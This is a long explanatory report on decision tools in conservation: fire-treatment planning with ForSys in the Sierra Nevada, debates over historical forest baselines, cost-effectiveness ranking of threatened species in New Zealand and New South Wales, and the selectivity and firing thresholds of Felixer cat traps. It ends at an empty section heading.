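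The partners also use the predicted benefits to raise money, so they have a reason to emphasize the benefits funders will pay for. *Return on investment applications in forest management and landscape restoration* (Manley, Evans and Sloggy, 2026) warns that scores based on return on investment tend to include benefits that are easy to calculate, such as stored carbon, and leave out harder ones, such as biodiversity. A wealthy water company could steer projects towards protecting its own supply. Safford and colleagues acknowledge that if a group leaves biodiversity out of its priorities, their platform cannot optimize for it.

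### Fire risk or resilience in the Sierra Nevada

In *Going slow to go fast*, Manley and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of objective matters. They used ForSys to make two sets of plans for 978,000 hectares of the central Sierra Nevada around Lake Tahoe, about 840,000 of them forested.

The fire plan's objective was to make fires likely to be low in severity, and a place counted as in good condition if a fire there had more than a 75 percent chance of being so. The ecosystem plan's objective was to improve as many aspects of the forest as possible. Places were rated by an average of 21 measures covering forest structure, fire, community safety, carbon and biodiversity. This average took account of conditions projected to 2060 under a severe climate scenario.

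Both plans put land around buildings and power lines first. The fire plan then moved to places in poor condition where a changing climate made recovery unlikely, and left old forest and other high-value habitat until last. The ecosystem plan reversed the order of these later priorities. Each plan had two versions, which raised the share of land in good condition to either 50 or 75 percent in every part of the landscape.

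| | Before | Fire plan, 50% | Fire plan, 75% | Ecosystem plan, 50% | Ecosystem plan, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hectares treated | – | 150,000 | 331,000 | 327,000 | 491,000 |
| Low-severity fire | −0.35 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Overall resilience | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Carbon | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Biodiversity | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

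The scores run from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). At the 75 percent level, the fire plan reduced fire risk more than the ecosystem plan and treated 160,000 fewer hectares, or a third less land, but it lowered the carbon and biodiversity scores. The ecosystem plan kept the carbon score steady and slightly improved biodiversity. Per hectare treated, the fire plan was 83 percent more efficient at reducing fire risk, and the ecosystem plan was 50 percent more efficient at raising resilience.

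At the lower level, only 64,000 hectares appeared in both plans, about 15 percent of all the land that either one selected. At the higher level, the shared area grew to 252,000 hectares, or 44 percent. (The paper gives 31 percent because its total counts the shared land twice.) But the plans called for different work on the shared land. To reach 75 percent, the fire plan had to include heavy thinning in nearly half of the high-value forest in moderate condition, most of it old, where the ecosystem plan called for lighter work. An agency could therefore pursue both objectives fairly easily at first but would have to choose between them later.

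The size of the gains and losses is less certain than the maps. Manley and colleagues assigned the effects of treatment by rule instead of modelling them, so treated land automatically received the highest score on the measures that the treatment targeted. They assumed that the fire plan would reduce any canopy cover above 40 percent to between 25 and 40 percent, and that the ecosystem plan would thin only the densest canopies, and less severely. The fire plan's loss of biodiversity results largely from these assumptions. The fire plan also divided the landscape into 382 fire-control areas, while the ecosystem plan used 119 watersheds, and this difference probably affected how efficiently each could reach its priorities. Manley and colleagues describe the results as instructive and not predictive.

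### The historical range of variation

The ecosystem plan based its assessment of forests partly on their future condition. Many Forest Service plans instead use a baseline called the historical range of variation, which is the spread of conditions a landscape passed through under earlier climates and fires. For example, open ground might have varied between 10 and 40 percent of the landscape. A range suits forests better than a single date because any one year might have followed a huge fire or a long period with little fire.

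The Forest Service's 2012 planning rule tells managers to keep ecosystems within the range expected under the "natural disturbance regimes of the current climatic period". McGarigal, Mallek and colleagues (2019), in *Departure from the Modeling Historical Range of Variability*, estimated that range for the upper Yuba River watershed in California's Tahoe National Forest. They simulated fire and regrowth under the conditions of about 1550 to 1850, before large numbers of American settlers arrived. In the simulations, fires burned an area equal to the whole watershed every 29 years. On average, about 13 percent of the burning was severe, meaning it killed more than 75 percent of the canopy.

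Compared with this baseline, today's watershed has too much middle-aged forest and too little old forest. Dry mixed-conifer forest has become too dense, but thinning isn't needed everywhere, because moist mixed-conifer forest has too little closed canopy. In the simulations, current management did not bring the landscape closer to its historical range. The most successful scenarios combined several kinds of treatment and treated about four times as much land as the agency does now. Prescribed fire alone generally did worse than fire combined with thinning, even when it covered more land.

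To use this baseline in a planning tool, somebody has to turn it into a score. McGarigal, Estes and colleagues (2022), in *Northern Sierra Historical Range of Variability and Current Landscape Departure*, did so for a larger area that includes the Yuba. They simulated 1,500 years in five-year steps, discarded the first 500, and used the remaining 200 snapshots to find the historical range for each unit of about 20 hectares. A unit's departure score shows how far its present condition is from its historical range on 11 measures. Vibrant Planet, where several of the researchers worked, began adding these scores to Land Tender, its planning tool at the time, to help users decide which stands to treat.

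The modellers produced two versions of the score. "Absolute" departure counts differences in either direction, while "negative" departure counts only shortfalls, such as too little open ground, too few large trees or too little variety. Suppose 10 to 40 percent of a unit was historically open ground. If 5 percent is open now, both versions count a departure. If a severe fire has left 60 percent open, only the absolute version counts the excess, although the negative version may still register the loss of large trees. McGarigal and colleagues chose the negative version because people restoring forests worry most about shortfalls. That preference is reasonable in a crowded forest, but it puts more weight on opening up dense stands than on closing bare ones.

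The North Yuba project used such a baseline in its planning. It covers 275,000 acres (about 111,000 hectares), and nine organizations plan it together. According to Vibrant Planet's slides, *A Cloud-Based Planning and Monitoring Tool* (2022), planners used the historical range and laser scans of the forest to develop the project, a measure of "restorative return on investment" to estimate where to treat, and ForSys to draw the boundaries of smaller project areas. The Tahoe National Forest approved work on about 13,000 hectares in July 2023 and later on about 12,000 more near the community of Camptonville, according to YubaNet's *North Yuba Forest Partnership advances wildfire risk reduction near Camptonville*.

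### What were the dry forests like?

McGarigal and colleagues used data, published studies and expert opinion to tune how often, how widely and how severely fires burned in their model, which then simulated the resulting forests. A modeller who thought light fires were rarer would tune the same model differently and get a denser baseline forest, so many stands that now look overcrowded would fall within the historical range.

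In *Evidence for widespread changes in the structure, composition, and fire regimes of western North American forests*, Hagmann, Hessburg and colleagues (2021) argue for the majority view that frequent fires, mostly of low or moderate severity, kept dry forests open and dominated by large trees. These fires became rare when livestock ate the grass that carried them, when colonization disrupted burning by Indigenous peoples, and when agencies began putting fires out.

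Baker, Hanson and colleagues (2023) replied in *Countering Omitted Evidence of Variable Historical Forests and Fire Regime in Western USA Dry Forests* that these forests varied widely, with both dense and open stands, and that severe fires were a normal part of the fire regime. They argue that much of the thinning that agencies call restoration would make forests more uniform and open than they were historically.

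Tree rings are the main evidence for frequent fire. A fire that wounds a tree without killing it leaves a scar that researchers can date to the year, and some old pines have a dozen or more. Severe fires leave few scars because they kill the trees that would have been scarred. Researchers identify these fires by looking for stands in which most trees started growing at about the same time. Baker, Hanson and colleagues cite at least 18 tree-ring studies that they say are evidence of mixed-severity fire.

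Land surveys are the minority's most distinctive evidence. In the nineteenth century, government surveyors divided the West into square miles and marked the corners by cutting marks into nearby trees. They recorded each tree's species, diameter and distance from the corner. Short distances suggest a dense forest. If trees stand at random with a density of D per square metre, the average distance from a point to the nearest tree is 1/(2√D) metres, so an average of 5 metres means 100 trees per hectare. Because density varies with the inverse square of this distance, underestimating the distance by 20 percent makes the forest look 56 percent denser than it was.

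William Baker and Mark Williams used a more complicated method, which estimates the ground area each tree occupies. *Evaluating a new method for reconstructing forest conditions from General Land Office survey records* (Levine, Cogbill and colleagues, 2017) tested it by applying the surveyors' sampling scheme to six stands in which researchers had already mapped every tree. The method's density estimates were 1.2 to 3.8 times too high. Baker and Williams replied that the test had applied their method incorrectly. The dispute is unresolved, but given these results, the method needs a convincing success on other forests of known density before planners rely on it.

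Timber inventories from the early twentieth century offer a more direct count, because foresters walked long strips through the forest and tallied the trees. *Operational resilience in western US frequent-fire forests* (North, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) compared such records from 1911 with modern data for parts of the Sierra Nevada. The number of trees had risen six- or sevenfold, while the average tree was half the size. Baker and Hanson object that early crews missed trees and that some inventories left out areas of small or burned forest. Hagmann and others reject these criticisms.

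The dispute has become harsh. Hagmann and colleagues say that the evidence for dense historical forests and severe fires depends on methods that fail when other researchers check them. Baker, Hanson and colleagues say that the 2021 Hagmann review omitted so many contrary studies, early photographs and eyewitness accounts that it amounts to a "falsification of the scientific record".

The evidence is stronger for the majority view among fire ecologists. Fire scars and early tree counts both support it, even though they have different weaknesses. The minority is right that an average can hide dense pockets and patches of severe fire, which is a good reason to plan with a range and leave some stands untreated.

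The two sides can be closer on severe fire than their language suggests. In the Yuba simulation, fires burned an area equal to the whole watershed every 29 years. About 13 percent of that burning was severe, so severe fire would take roughly 220 years to cover the same area. In a 2014 reconstruction for the northern Sierra, Baker estimated 281 years. The definitions differ somewhat, but the planning tool's baseline does not seem to contain less severe fire than Baker's. The two sides disagree more about how much light fire burned between severe fires and how crowded the trees were.

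Later work has also produced some agreement. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases in area burned* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared modern fires with fire scars from more than 1,800 sites. Even in 2020, a record year in recent decades, fires reached only 6 percent of the sites, about the historical average for a single year. *Contemporary Wildfires Not More Severe Than Historically* (Baker, 2024) also calls for more fire, but of all severities, and disputes Parks and colleagues' view that modern fires are unusually severe. The two camps now disagree mainly about whether managers should thin dense forests before letting fire back in.

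### A baseline from a cooler climate

Even if the majority is right about the forests of 1850, managers would still have to decide whether to recreate them. The reference period for the Yuba, 1550 to 1850, fell within a cool spell known as the Little Ice Age. The planning rule calls for the range under the current climatic period, which is warmer than those centuries.

The usual defence of historical targets is that the old forests survived centuries of drought and fire, so their structure is a useful guide even if the exact numbers are out of date. Trees in sparser forests compete less for water, and large pines with thick bark survive most low flames. Warming may strengthen this argument in many places, because a hotter, drier site can support fewer trees than it did in 1850. The right target there could be more open than the historical one. Evidence that the old forests were dense would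 not show that dense forests are safe now.

The defence is weaker at low elevations, where some burned forests may not grow back. Restoring the historical forest there could waste money on trees that the climate will kill. The ecosystem plan in the Sierra comparison ranked such places last for this reason. The fire plan ranked them near the top because its goal was to change how they burn, which did not depend on the forest recovering.

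Managers can also justify thinning without appealing to history. Davis, Peeler and colleagues (2024), in *Tamm review*, combined studies of wildfires that reached treated forests across the western United States. Where crews had thinned and then burned, or had only burned, the fires were 62 to 72 percent less severe than in untreated forest. Thinning alone reduced severity less because it leaves fuel on the ground. These results don't depend on what the forests looked like in 1850. They show that treatment can reduce severity, but they don't establish how much severe fire people should want.

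### Spotted owls and burned forest

The California spotted owl nests in old forest with large trees and a closed canopy. Heavy thinning can damage that habitat, and so can the fires that thinning is meant to prevent. In 2014, the King Fire burned through a long-studied owl population in the Sierra Nevada. *Megafires* (Jones, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2016) reports that owls disappeared from severely burned sites at a much higher rate than from other sites. *Effects of post-fire logging on California spotted owl occupancy* (Hanson, Bond and Lee, 2018) blames logging after fires for much of the harm that others attribute to severe fire.

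This disagreement can change what a planning tool recommends. In the two-stand example, severe fire scored −80 for owl habitat and thinning stand Y was worth 12.5 points. If owls cope well with burned forest and the right score is −20, thinning avoids only 7.5 points of fire damage and does 10 points of harm. The tool would then not thin Y, whatever the weight on owls. Studies of owls could in principle settle which score is closer. So far, the stronger evidence is that large, severe fires harm owls, but it doesn't justify thinning their nest sites as heavily as the land around a village.

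The black-backed woodpecker feeds on beetle larvae in trees that a fire has recently killed, so its response function should rise with fire severity, at least until the burned patches become very large. Most tools let users add such a species, but if nobody does, the formula treats every reduction in severe fire as a gain or as neutral, and dead trees as a loss. Adding the woodpecker would lower the score for thinning some remote stands but would barely change scores near houses, because the houses would have much more weight than the woodpecker.

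### Disputed science in court

Courts have mainly considered whether agencies addressed the dispute over thinning. In *Bark v. United States Forest Service* (2020), environmental groups challenged a thinning project near Mount Hood in Oregon, citing expert opinion that thinning might not make fires less severe. A federal appeals court ruled that the project's effects were controversial and uncertain enough to require a full environmental impact statement, and that the Forest Service had not properly engaged with the opposing evidence.

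The judges did not decide who was right about fire. Their ruling suggests that if an agency designs a project with ForSys or the Vibrant Planet Platform, a map of high scores will be a weak defence unless the agency can explain the response functions behind it. An agency that had also run the plan with the critics' numbers could at least show which stands it would treat under both sets.

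## Ranking threatened species for funding in New Zealand and New South Wales

Few governments can afford to save all their threatened species, so they have to weigh them against each other. In *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009) objected that the usual rankings are based on how endangered or valuable a species is and leave out the cost of saving it and the likelihood of success. They proposed the Project Prioritization Protocol, a formula that ranks projects by their expected benefit per dollar.

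### The formula

score = W × B × S / C

| Term | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| W (weight) | How much the species counts relative to others | The agency or government |
| B (benefit) | How much the project would raise the species' chance of survival if it worked | Experts on the species |
| S (success) | The chance that the project works | The same experts, helped by people who have run similar projects |
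| C (cost) | The cost of the project over many years | Managers, using records of past spending |

The agency funds projects in order of score until the money runs out. The ranking is meant to maximize the total of W × B × S within the budget. If every weight is 1, that total is the expected number of extra species that will survive.

Suppose species A has a weight of 1. Its project would raise its chance of survival by 0.5, has an 80 percent chance of working and costs 2 million, so it scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.20 per million. Species B has a weight of 2, a gain of 0.3, a 90 percent chance of success and a cost of 3 million, so it scores 0.18 and ranks second. B moves ahead of A if its weight is above about 2.2. At a weight of 2.5, for example, it scores 0.225.

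With B's weight still at 2, B also moves ahead if the experts estimate A's gain at 0.44 instead of 0.5, and nobody can forecast survival precisely enough to distinguish the two.

### New Zealand's results

Joseph and colleagues tried the protocol on projects for 32 threatened species in New Zealand. With equal weights, 16 of the projects could be funded. Weighting each project by the value of its species reduced the number to 11, because some of the more valuable species were expensive or risky to save. Whether the weighting justifies funding five fewer projects depends on how much more valuable those species are.

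New Zealand's Department of Conservation was the first agency to adopt the protocol. Its version gave extra weight to species found nowhere else and to species with few close relatives.

When New Zealand's Auditor-General reviewed the Department of Conservation's work in 2012, the department was actively managing about 200 of 2,800 threatened species and an eighth of the land in its care (RNZ's *DOC only slowing biodiversity decline*, 2012). The audit concluded that the department had at best slowed the decline of biodiversity. Forest & Bird, a conservation organization, blamed government attacks on the department's funding and staffing. A follow-up audit found limited progress on the eight recommendations from 2012 (RNZ's *DOC making little progress on biodiversity recommendations*, 2016). These findings don't test the ranking formula, because even a perfect ranking would have left most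 species without help on that budget.

### How New South Wales estimated the numbers

Twelve years after a 1995 law on threatened species, only a tenth of those species in the Australian state of New South Wales had a recovery plan, so the state needed a new method. *The feasibility of applying a cost-effective approach for assigning priorities* (Szabo, Briggs and colleagues, 2009) examined whether the New Zealand approach could work there. In December 2013, the state launched Saving our Species, a program based on that approach.

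The program's objective is to maximize the number of threatened species that are secure in the wild for 100 years. A species counts as secure if it has a 95 percent chance of still having a viable population at the end of that time. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes how New South Wales consulted 262 experts and designed projects for 368 species, of which 312 were plants. Each project included only the sites and actions needed to reach the 95 percent level. The state dropped New Zealand's weights, so every species counted equally.

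Staff calculated a project's benefit by asking a panel of experts how likely the species was to have a viable population in 100 years without the project, and subtracting that probability from 0.95. They gave the experts starting values based on how threatened the species was.

| Threat category | Chance without a project | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Endangered | 0.30 | 0.65 |
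| Critically endangered | 0.05 | 0.90 |

So even with equal weights, a critically endangered species scores 18 times as high as a vulnerable one if cost and chance of success are the same. Panels could change the starting values, but their answers differed from those values by only 0.15 on average.

To estimate a project's chance of success, experts judged how likely it was that managers could carry out each action, that the action would control the threat, and that the species would respond. The formula multiplied all these probabilities together. An action with a 90 percent chance on each of the three has a 73 percent chance overall, and a project with five such actions has a 21 percent chance.

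Multiplying the actions' chances of success penalizes careful planning, because it treats a project as a failure if any one action fails, even when the others would be enough. Panels often added extra sites so that one fire or disease could not wipe out a whole species, but every action at an extra site lowered the calculated chance of success. The lowest calculated chance for any project was about 1 in 80,000, which is hard to believe for a project that experts had designed to succeed.

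Project costs over 50 years ranged from about A$17,000 to A$23.5 million. Brazill-Boast and colleagues varied all the estimates in 10,500 simulations to see how far the rankings could move. A project's likely range averaged 60 places, so the state sorted projects into five broad bands instead of using exact ranks. In the simulations, they also set a minimum chance of success of 0.1, which limited the penalty for complicated projects.

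### Cheap plants first

Animals made up 47 of the 368 species but only 3 of the 80 in the top band. An animal may need fox control over a large area for decades, whereas a rare plant may live on one hillside where a fence and some weeding will protect it. Projects with high scores were mostly cheap, and Brazill-Boast and colleagues found no significant relationship between score and either benefit or chance of success.

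The first 100 species on the list would cost about $483,000 a year, the first 200 about $1.8 million and the first 300 about $4.9 million. All 368 would cost $9.8 million. The last 68 species would account for half of that, at roughly $72,000 each per year, compared with less than $5,000 each for the first 100.

The state used discretion in applying the list. It kept paying for projects already under way when their rank dropped, because stopping early can waste what has been spent. It also considered factors that weren't in the formula, such as whether local volunteers were already involved.

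### Koalas and other iconic species

The program sorts threatened species into groups called management streams, and the original ranking formula applied only to "site-managed" species, which the state can protect at a few known places. It left out wide-ranging species, poorly known ones, those that seemed safe without help, and those with less than a tenth of their population in New South Wales. Leaving out a species because it lives mostly in other states has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero in the formula.

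Species that the public especially values have their own stream. The NSW Government originally named six iconic species: the koala, the brush-tailed rock wallaby, the southern corroboree frog, two ground-dwelling birds (the malleefowl and the plains-wanderer) and the Wollemi pine. These species had priority for funding regardless of how they would have scored.

The iconic stream had a budget of $9.1 million for 2016–21, and the site-managed stream had $24.5 million. The NSW Government's *Saving our Species Annual Report 2018–19* lists 7 iconic projects and 291 site-managed ones, an average of about $1.3 million for each iconic project and $84,000 for each site-managed one. If the benefits and chances of success were similar, an iconic species would need a weight of about 15 to justify the difference. This comparison is rough because the number of projects varied from year to year. Because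 the two streams were separate, the formula didn't include this weight, and nobody had to defend it in public.

A separate funding stream has an advantage over a high weight because it limits how much money can go to the popular species. In the CAPTAIN simulations, by contrast, a reward based on commercial value led the program to give up many species for a few valuable ones.

The state used newer tools to choose projects for 2021–26. One, the Conservation Hotspots Tool, ranked 682 species and ecological communities (groups of species that live together) and searched for places where one action would help several. This corrects a weakness of ranking projects one by one, where fox control that protects three species may look like poor value for each. The ranking now included iconic species too. Staff could then argue for particular species on grounds including their ecological role, value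 to the community and importance to First Nations people.

The New South Wales environment department's current framework, *Saving our Species* (NSW DCCEEW, 2024), puts site-managed species first and describes iconic species as "also a high priority". Adding a species to the iconic stream requires an application to the minister.

### What the auditors found

The Audit Office of New South Wales examined the program in August 2024. Its report, *Threatened species and ecological communities*, describes the method for choosing projects as robust, but the department had not adequately documented why each stream received its share of the money. For example, wide-ranging species made up about 9 percent of the list, but their stream's share of the budget fell from 9 to 3 percent. The formula plays no part in these allocations, which affect more species than a small error in the formula would.

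In 2022–23 the program acted on 364 species and ecological communities, or 31 percent of those on the state's list. It had acted on 450 four years earlier, before the government cut funding by a quarter. The other 69 percent received nothing from the program, not even monitoring. The department considered about 428 of them a high priority.

The department reported that 85 percent of the species it assessed were "on track" to be secure. That figure included species with little or no monitoring data whose threats had not been reduced as planned. Without them, it was 72 percent. Managers had confirmed that populations were meeting their targets for only 34 percent of species. The department counted the coastal emu, a small and isolated population, as on track from 2019 to 2023, although the 2023 estimate of fewer than 50 birds suggested that it was still declining.

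These results show how the program is doing, but judging how well the formula ranks species would require comparing them with what the same money would have achieved under another ranking. Brazill-Boast and colleagues offer a partial comparison. The old program carried out every priority action for 49 species in 2007–11, while the new one planned to do so for more than 300 in 2017–21. Much of the increase may be due to a larger budget, and planned work doesn't guarantee recovery.

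The environment minister, Penny Sharpe, promised to carry out all the auditors' recommendations, according to AAP's *NSW did nothing in a year to help most at-risk species*. An evaluation finished in November 2025 made eight more recommendations (NSW DCCEEW's *Saving our Species 2021–26 program evaluation report*). In June 2026 the government announced a new three-year funding cycle with more money. In The Greens' *More actual ambition is needed to Save our Species* (2026), Sue Higginson, a Greens member of the state parliament, welcomed the increase but complained that the state still allows logging and land clearing in important habitat.

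### The argument over triage

Critics call methods like the protocol "triage", the word for sorting patients when doctors cannot treat everyone at once. On a battlefield, triage can mean leaving the worst wounded to die so that others live. The ecologist Stuart Pimm titled a 2000 essay in *Science* "Against triage".

Some critics object that the protocol accepts extinction. The New South Wales starting values give a critically endangered species without a project a 5 percent chance of surviving for a century, so leaving it unfunded means expecting to lose it. Experts can also be wrong about which species are hopeless. New Zealand's black robin was down to five birds in 1980, with only one productive female, and there are now more than 200.

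The formula doesn't automatically reject such a species. A project with a gain of 0.9, a 10 percent chance of success and a cost of $200,000 scores 0.45 per million, more than twice as much as species A in the earlier example. If the same project cost $5 million, it would score 0.018 and almost certainly get no funding. A species can be expensive to save because people have destroyed most of its habitat, in which case that past damage lowers its rank.

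Critics also object to treating the budget as fixed, since a government can spend more on wildlife, whereas a battlefield doctor can't order more surgeons. The state's own figures support them. The site-managed stream's budget for 2016–21 was about $4.9 million a year, roughly the estimated cost of the first 300 species. Doubling it would have covered all 368, with no need to rank them. This comparison is approximate, because the program paid many of its staff from another part of the budget. The Biodiversity Council's *Damning audit of NSW threatened species programs* (2024) likewise blames a massive gap in funding.

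Defenders reply that every budget ranks species, even if nobody writes the ranking down. Before the protocol, many agencies gave the most money to popular species or to the most endangered ones, without checking what it would achieve. Brazill-Boast and colleagues argue that "the alternative to strategic prioritisation is non-strategic prioritisation". A formula at least lets outsiders see which species miss out and challenge the numbers. It can also help people argue for a bigger budget, because the list shows what each extra million would buy.

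The defenders of ranking are right about how to spend a given sum. Refusing to rank species would not have saved any of the 68 at the bottom of the list, and it could easily have led to the loss of some of the 300 above them. Their claim that openness attracts money is weaker. Brazill-Boast and colleagues saw the state's commitment of $100 million as evidence of the method's political value, but the government cut the program in 2021 even though the method was as open as before.

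### Weighing one species against another

The Wollemi pine and the grey-headed flying-fox both live in New South Wales. The pine is critically endangered, and fewer than 100 mature trees grow wild in a few remote gorges. The flying-fox, a large bat, is vulnerable but numbers in the hundreds of thousands.

With equal weights, the choice depends on benefit, chance of success and cost. The starting values give the pine a benefit of 0.90 and the flying-fox 0.05, so the pine comes first unless its project is much more expensive or much less likely to work. Equal weights may seem fair to people who think each species has the same right to exist, and they suit an agency whose legal duty is to prevent as many extinctions as possible.

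Weighting species by evolutionary distinctness favours the pine even more. The pine is the only living species in its genus, while the flying-fox's genus has about 60 other species. Losing the pine would end a lineage that split from its closest living relatives tens of millions of years ago.

Fixed weights work badly for this goal, because the value of saving one species depends on which of its relatives survive. Suppose two species share 50 million years of history that no other living species has, and split from each other 2 million years ago. Saving either one preserves 52 million years, and saving the other as well adds only 2 million. Dividing the shared history equally would give each a weight of 27 million years, which is too low for the first one saved and far too high for the second. DiversiPhy, another of the tools New South Wales now uses, selects the set of species that preserves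 the most history in total.

If the ranking includes a weight for cultural importance, the result depends on whom the agency asks. The Wollemi pine became famous after its discovery in 1994, and the state designated it an iconic species. Many people who live near flying-fox camps complain about the noise and smell, but the animal is a totem for some Aboriginal people. The state says it considers Aboriginal values when it sets priorities, but the auditors found that the program's working group on First Nations engagement had met only once, in March 2021. A cultural weight based mainly on fame would add to the advantage popular species already have in raising money.

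A weight for ecological role favours the flying-fox, which carries pollen and seeds over long distances between forests. If the two projects cost the same and were equally likely to succeed, the flying-fox would need a weight more than 18 times the pine's to rank first. Even then, the formula would measure benefit as the increase in the chance that a viable population exists in 100 years, but pollination depends on the number of animals. A few thousand flying-foxes might count as secure and still be too few to carry much pollen or seed. An agency that wants the pollination would do better to set a minimum number of flying-foxes as a constraint.

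## Automated traps that kill feral cats in Australia

The Felixer, an Australian device that poisons feral cats, determines whether to fire as an animal walks past, without a person approving the shot. By contrast, staff in New South Wales could overrule the ranking of threatened species before the state spent any money.

The case for killing feral cats rests on the harm they have done to native mammals. Australia has lost more than 30 mammal species since European settlement, and ecologists blame cats, often together with foxes, for at least 20 of those losses. *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools* (Robley, Woodford and colleagues, 2022) reports that cats threaten 43 listed species in Victoria. Cats prefer live prey, so they often ignore poisoned meat. But they groom themselves constantly, so a machine can poison them by spraying a toxin on their fur, which they then lick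 off. Read coined the name "grooming trap" for this machine in *Dying to be clean*. A 2015 national plan made such devices a very high priority, according to FAME, a charity that funds work on endangered species.

### How the trap recognizes a cat

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence where cats are likely to walk. Older models use laser rangefinders (lidar). To register a cat, two sensors about 23 cm above the ground must detect the animal, and a third at about 46 cm must not. A bettong, a marsupial the size of a rabbit, can pass under all three, and a tall animal sets off the upper one. The program also checks speed and angle, so it may ignore a cat that crouches or walks diagonally. The newest model in the published trials, version 3.2, adds a camera and image-recognition software.

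When an animal passes these checks, the trap squirts a gel onto its side from up to four metres away. The gel contains 8 mg of 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), a poison that many native animals tolerate better than cats do. In *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'*, Bowden, Hess and colleagues (2019) attribute the trap's selectivity to the poison and its delivery method as well as to the sensors.

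People choose the site, the range, the sensitivity and any recorded calls that might attract cats. They can also rule out poison in advance. The national guidance, *Feral cat management tool*, requires at least two weeks in which the trap only takes photographs. If the trap would have fired at more than 0.5 percent of the animals other than cats, nobody may load the poison.

### Where to set the threshold

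Let V be the value of removing a cat, L the harm of poisoning another animal, and p the probability that the animal in front of the trap is a cat. Firing gains pV on average and costs (1 − p)L, so it is justified when

p > L/(V + L)

This gives a threshold of 0.9 when L is nine times V, as in the earlier cat-trap example, and 0.99 when L is 99 times V.

The people who set up a Felixer don't enter V or L, but on the lidar models they choose a mode. In the longest published trial, reported in Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps for the control of feral*, lidar traps in "conservative" mode fired at 20 to 23 percent of passing cats and 0.41 percent of kangaroos. In "standard" mode they fired at 40 to 43 percent of cats and 2.25 percent of kangaroos. For every 1,000 cats and 1,000 kangaroos that pass, a trap in standard mode therefore fires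 at roughly 200 more cats and 18 more kangaroos. Switching to standard mode is worthwhile if a shot at a kangaroo is less than about 11 times as bad as a missed cat. The software also changed during the trial, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. The state parks agency allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months.

That caution protected animals that were in little danger. An average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to have an even chance of dying. A bilby, a burrowing marsupial that weighs about a kilogram, would have to swallow one and a half. A single L can't represent both. It would be better for the trap to fire when pV is greater than the expected harm to other species, found by multiplying the probability of each species by the harm to it and adding the results. Suppose V is 1, harm to a kangaroo is 0.1 and harm to a bilby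 is 20. If an animal is 80 percent likely to be a cat and otherwise almost certainly a kangaroo, it is worth firing at. If the alternative is a bilby instead, the expected harm is 0.2 × 20 = 4, five times the expected gain.

The simple rule also assumes that every shot at a cat kills it. Of nine shots at cats with tracking collars, six were fatal, and the other three failed because of faults in the traps. If only two-thirds of shots kill, V falls by a third and the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.93.

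### Hares and the value of p

An estimate of p from one place can be badly wrong in another. Robley and colleagues put 28 traps without poison at four sites in Victoria, for 16 to 33 days each. The traps would have fired at 41 percent of the cats and foxes that passed and at 7 percent of the other animals. Because other animals were much more common, only 47 percent of the triggers came from cats or foxes.

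Most of the mistakes involved European hares, and without hares the misfire rate was 0.12 percent. The traps would meet the 0.5 percent limit in the national guidance only if hares were not counted. Hares are an introduced species, and a manager who wants fewer of them might see the hare's suffering and the wasted cartridge as the only harms.

As traps reduce the number of cats, p also falls. Suppose a trap fires at 41 percent of cats and 0.12 percent of other animals. If one passing animal in ten is a cat, 97 percent of its shots will be at cats. Once only one in a hundred is a cat, that share falls to 78 percent, below a threshold of 90 percent, even though the trap hasn't changed. A manager could still justify those shots if the last few cats did enough damage to raise V.

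### Results in the field

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) describes a trial of 20 traps in a fenced desert paddock in South Australia. The researchers decided beforehand to count the trial as a success if the traps fired at more than 60 percent of passing cats and less than 5 percent of everything else that passed. The traps fired at 33 of 43 passing cats, or 77 percent, and at nothing else. The estimated number of cats fell by nearly two-thirds in six weeks, while cat activity in a neighbouring paddock without traps stayed about the same.

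The absence of misfires is only limited evidence that the traps are safe for native animals. Of the 1,024 other passes, 201 were by vehicles and only one was by a bilby. Burrowing bettongs passed 165 times, so the true misfire rate for bettongs could still be almost 2 percent.

Pedler and colleagues then used up to nine traps at a time over 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the far north-west of New South Wales. In the last year of the main test, cameras recorded 19 cats per 100 camera-nights in a partly fenced area with traps, compared with 46 in the open country next to it. The traps probably reduced cat activity, but it is impossible to tell by how much, because the trial had only one area of each kind and some traps had operated along the edge of the open area the year before.

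| Trial | Traps and area | Length | Cats | Shots at anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, fenced | 20 on 2,600 hectares | 6 weeks | About 48 before, 17 after | 0 of 1,024 passes |
| Sturt National Park, main area partly fenced | Up to 9, mainly on 10,400 hectares | 30 months | Activity 58% lower than outside | 11 of about 16,300 passes |
| Victoria, no poison | 28 at four sites | 16 to 33 days | – | 7% of passes, or 0.12% without hares |

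The traps at Sturt fired by mistake 11 times, at nine kangaroos, a bilby and a tumbleweed. Pedler and colleagues report a specificity of 99.93 percent, the share of non-target passes that the traps correctly ignored. About one in 28 of the 304 shots was a mistake. The traps with image recognition made no mistakes, but they were in use for only 601 nights. At the older models' rate, they would have made about 1.4 mistakes in that time, so even if they were no better, there was roughly a one in four chance of seeing none. The image-recognition traps fired at 44 percent of cats, about the same as the lidar models in standard mode.

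Read and Katherine Moseby, who worked on both trials, are shareholders in Thylation, the company behind the Felixer, and Read founded it. Other researchers collected and analysed the Felixer data at Sturt. Independent results are also good for some of the species the traps are meant to spare. According to slides from DBCA, Western Australia's conservation department, the traps did not target northern quolls, marsupial predators smaller than cats, on any of 200 visits. Young Tasmanian devils may be at greater risk.

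The South Australian trial used about nine times as many traps per hectare as the main area at Sturt, and its fence kept new cats out. *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control* (Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, 2023) describes unfenced sites in Western Australian forest with eight traps on 14,000 to 19,000 hectares. According to DBCA's summary of that work, cats may quickly move back into areas this size, so the traps have to stay for a long time.

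### The cat's death

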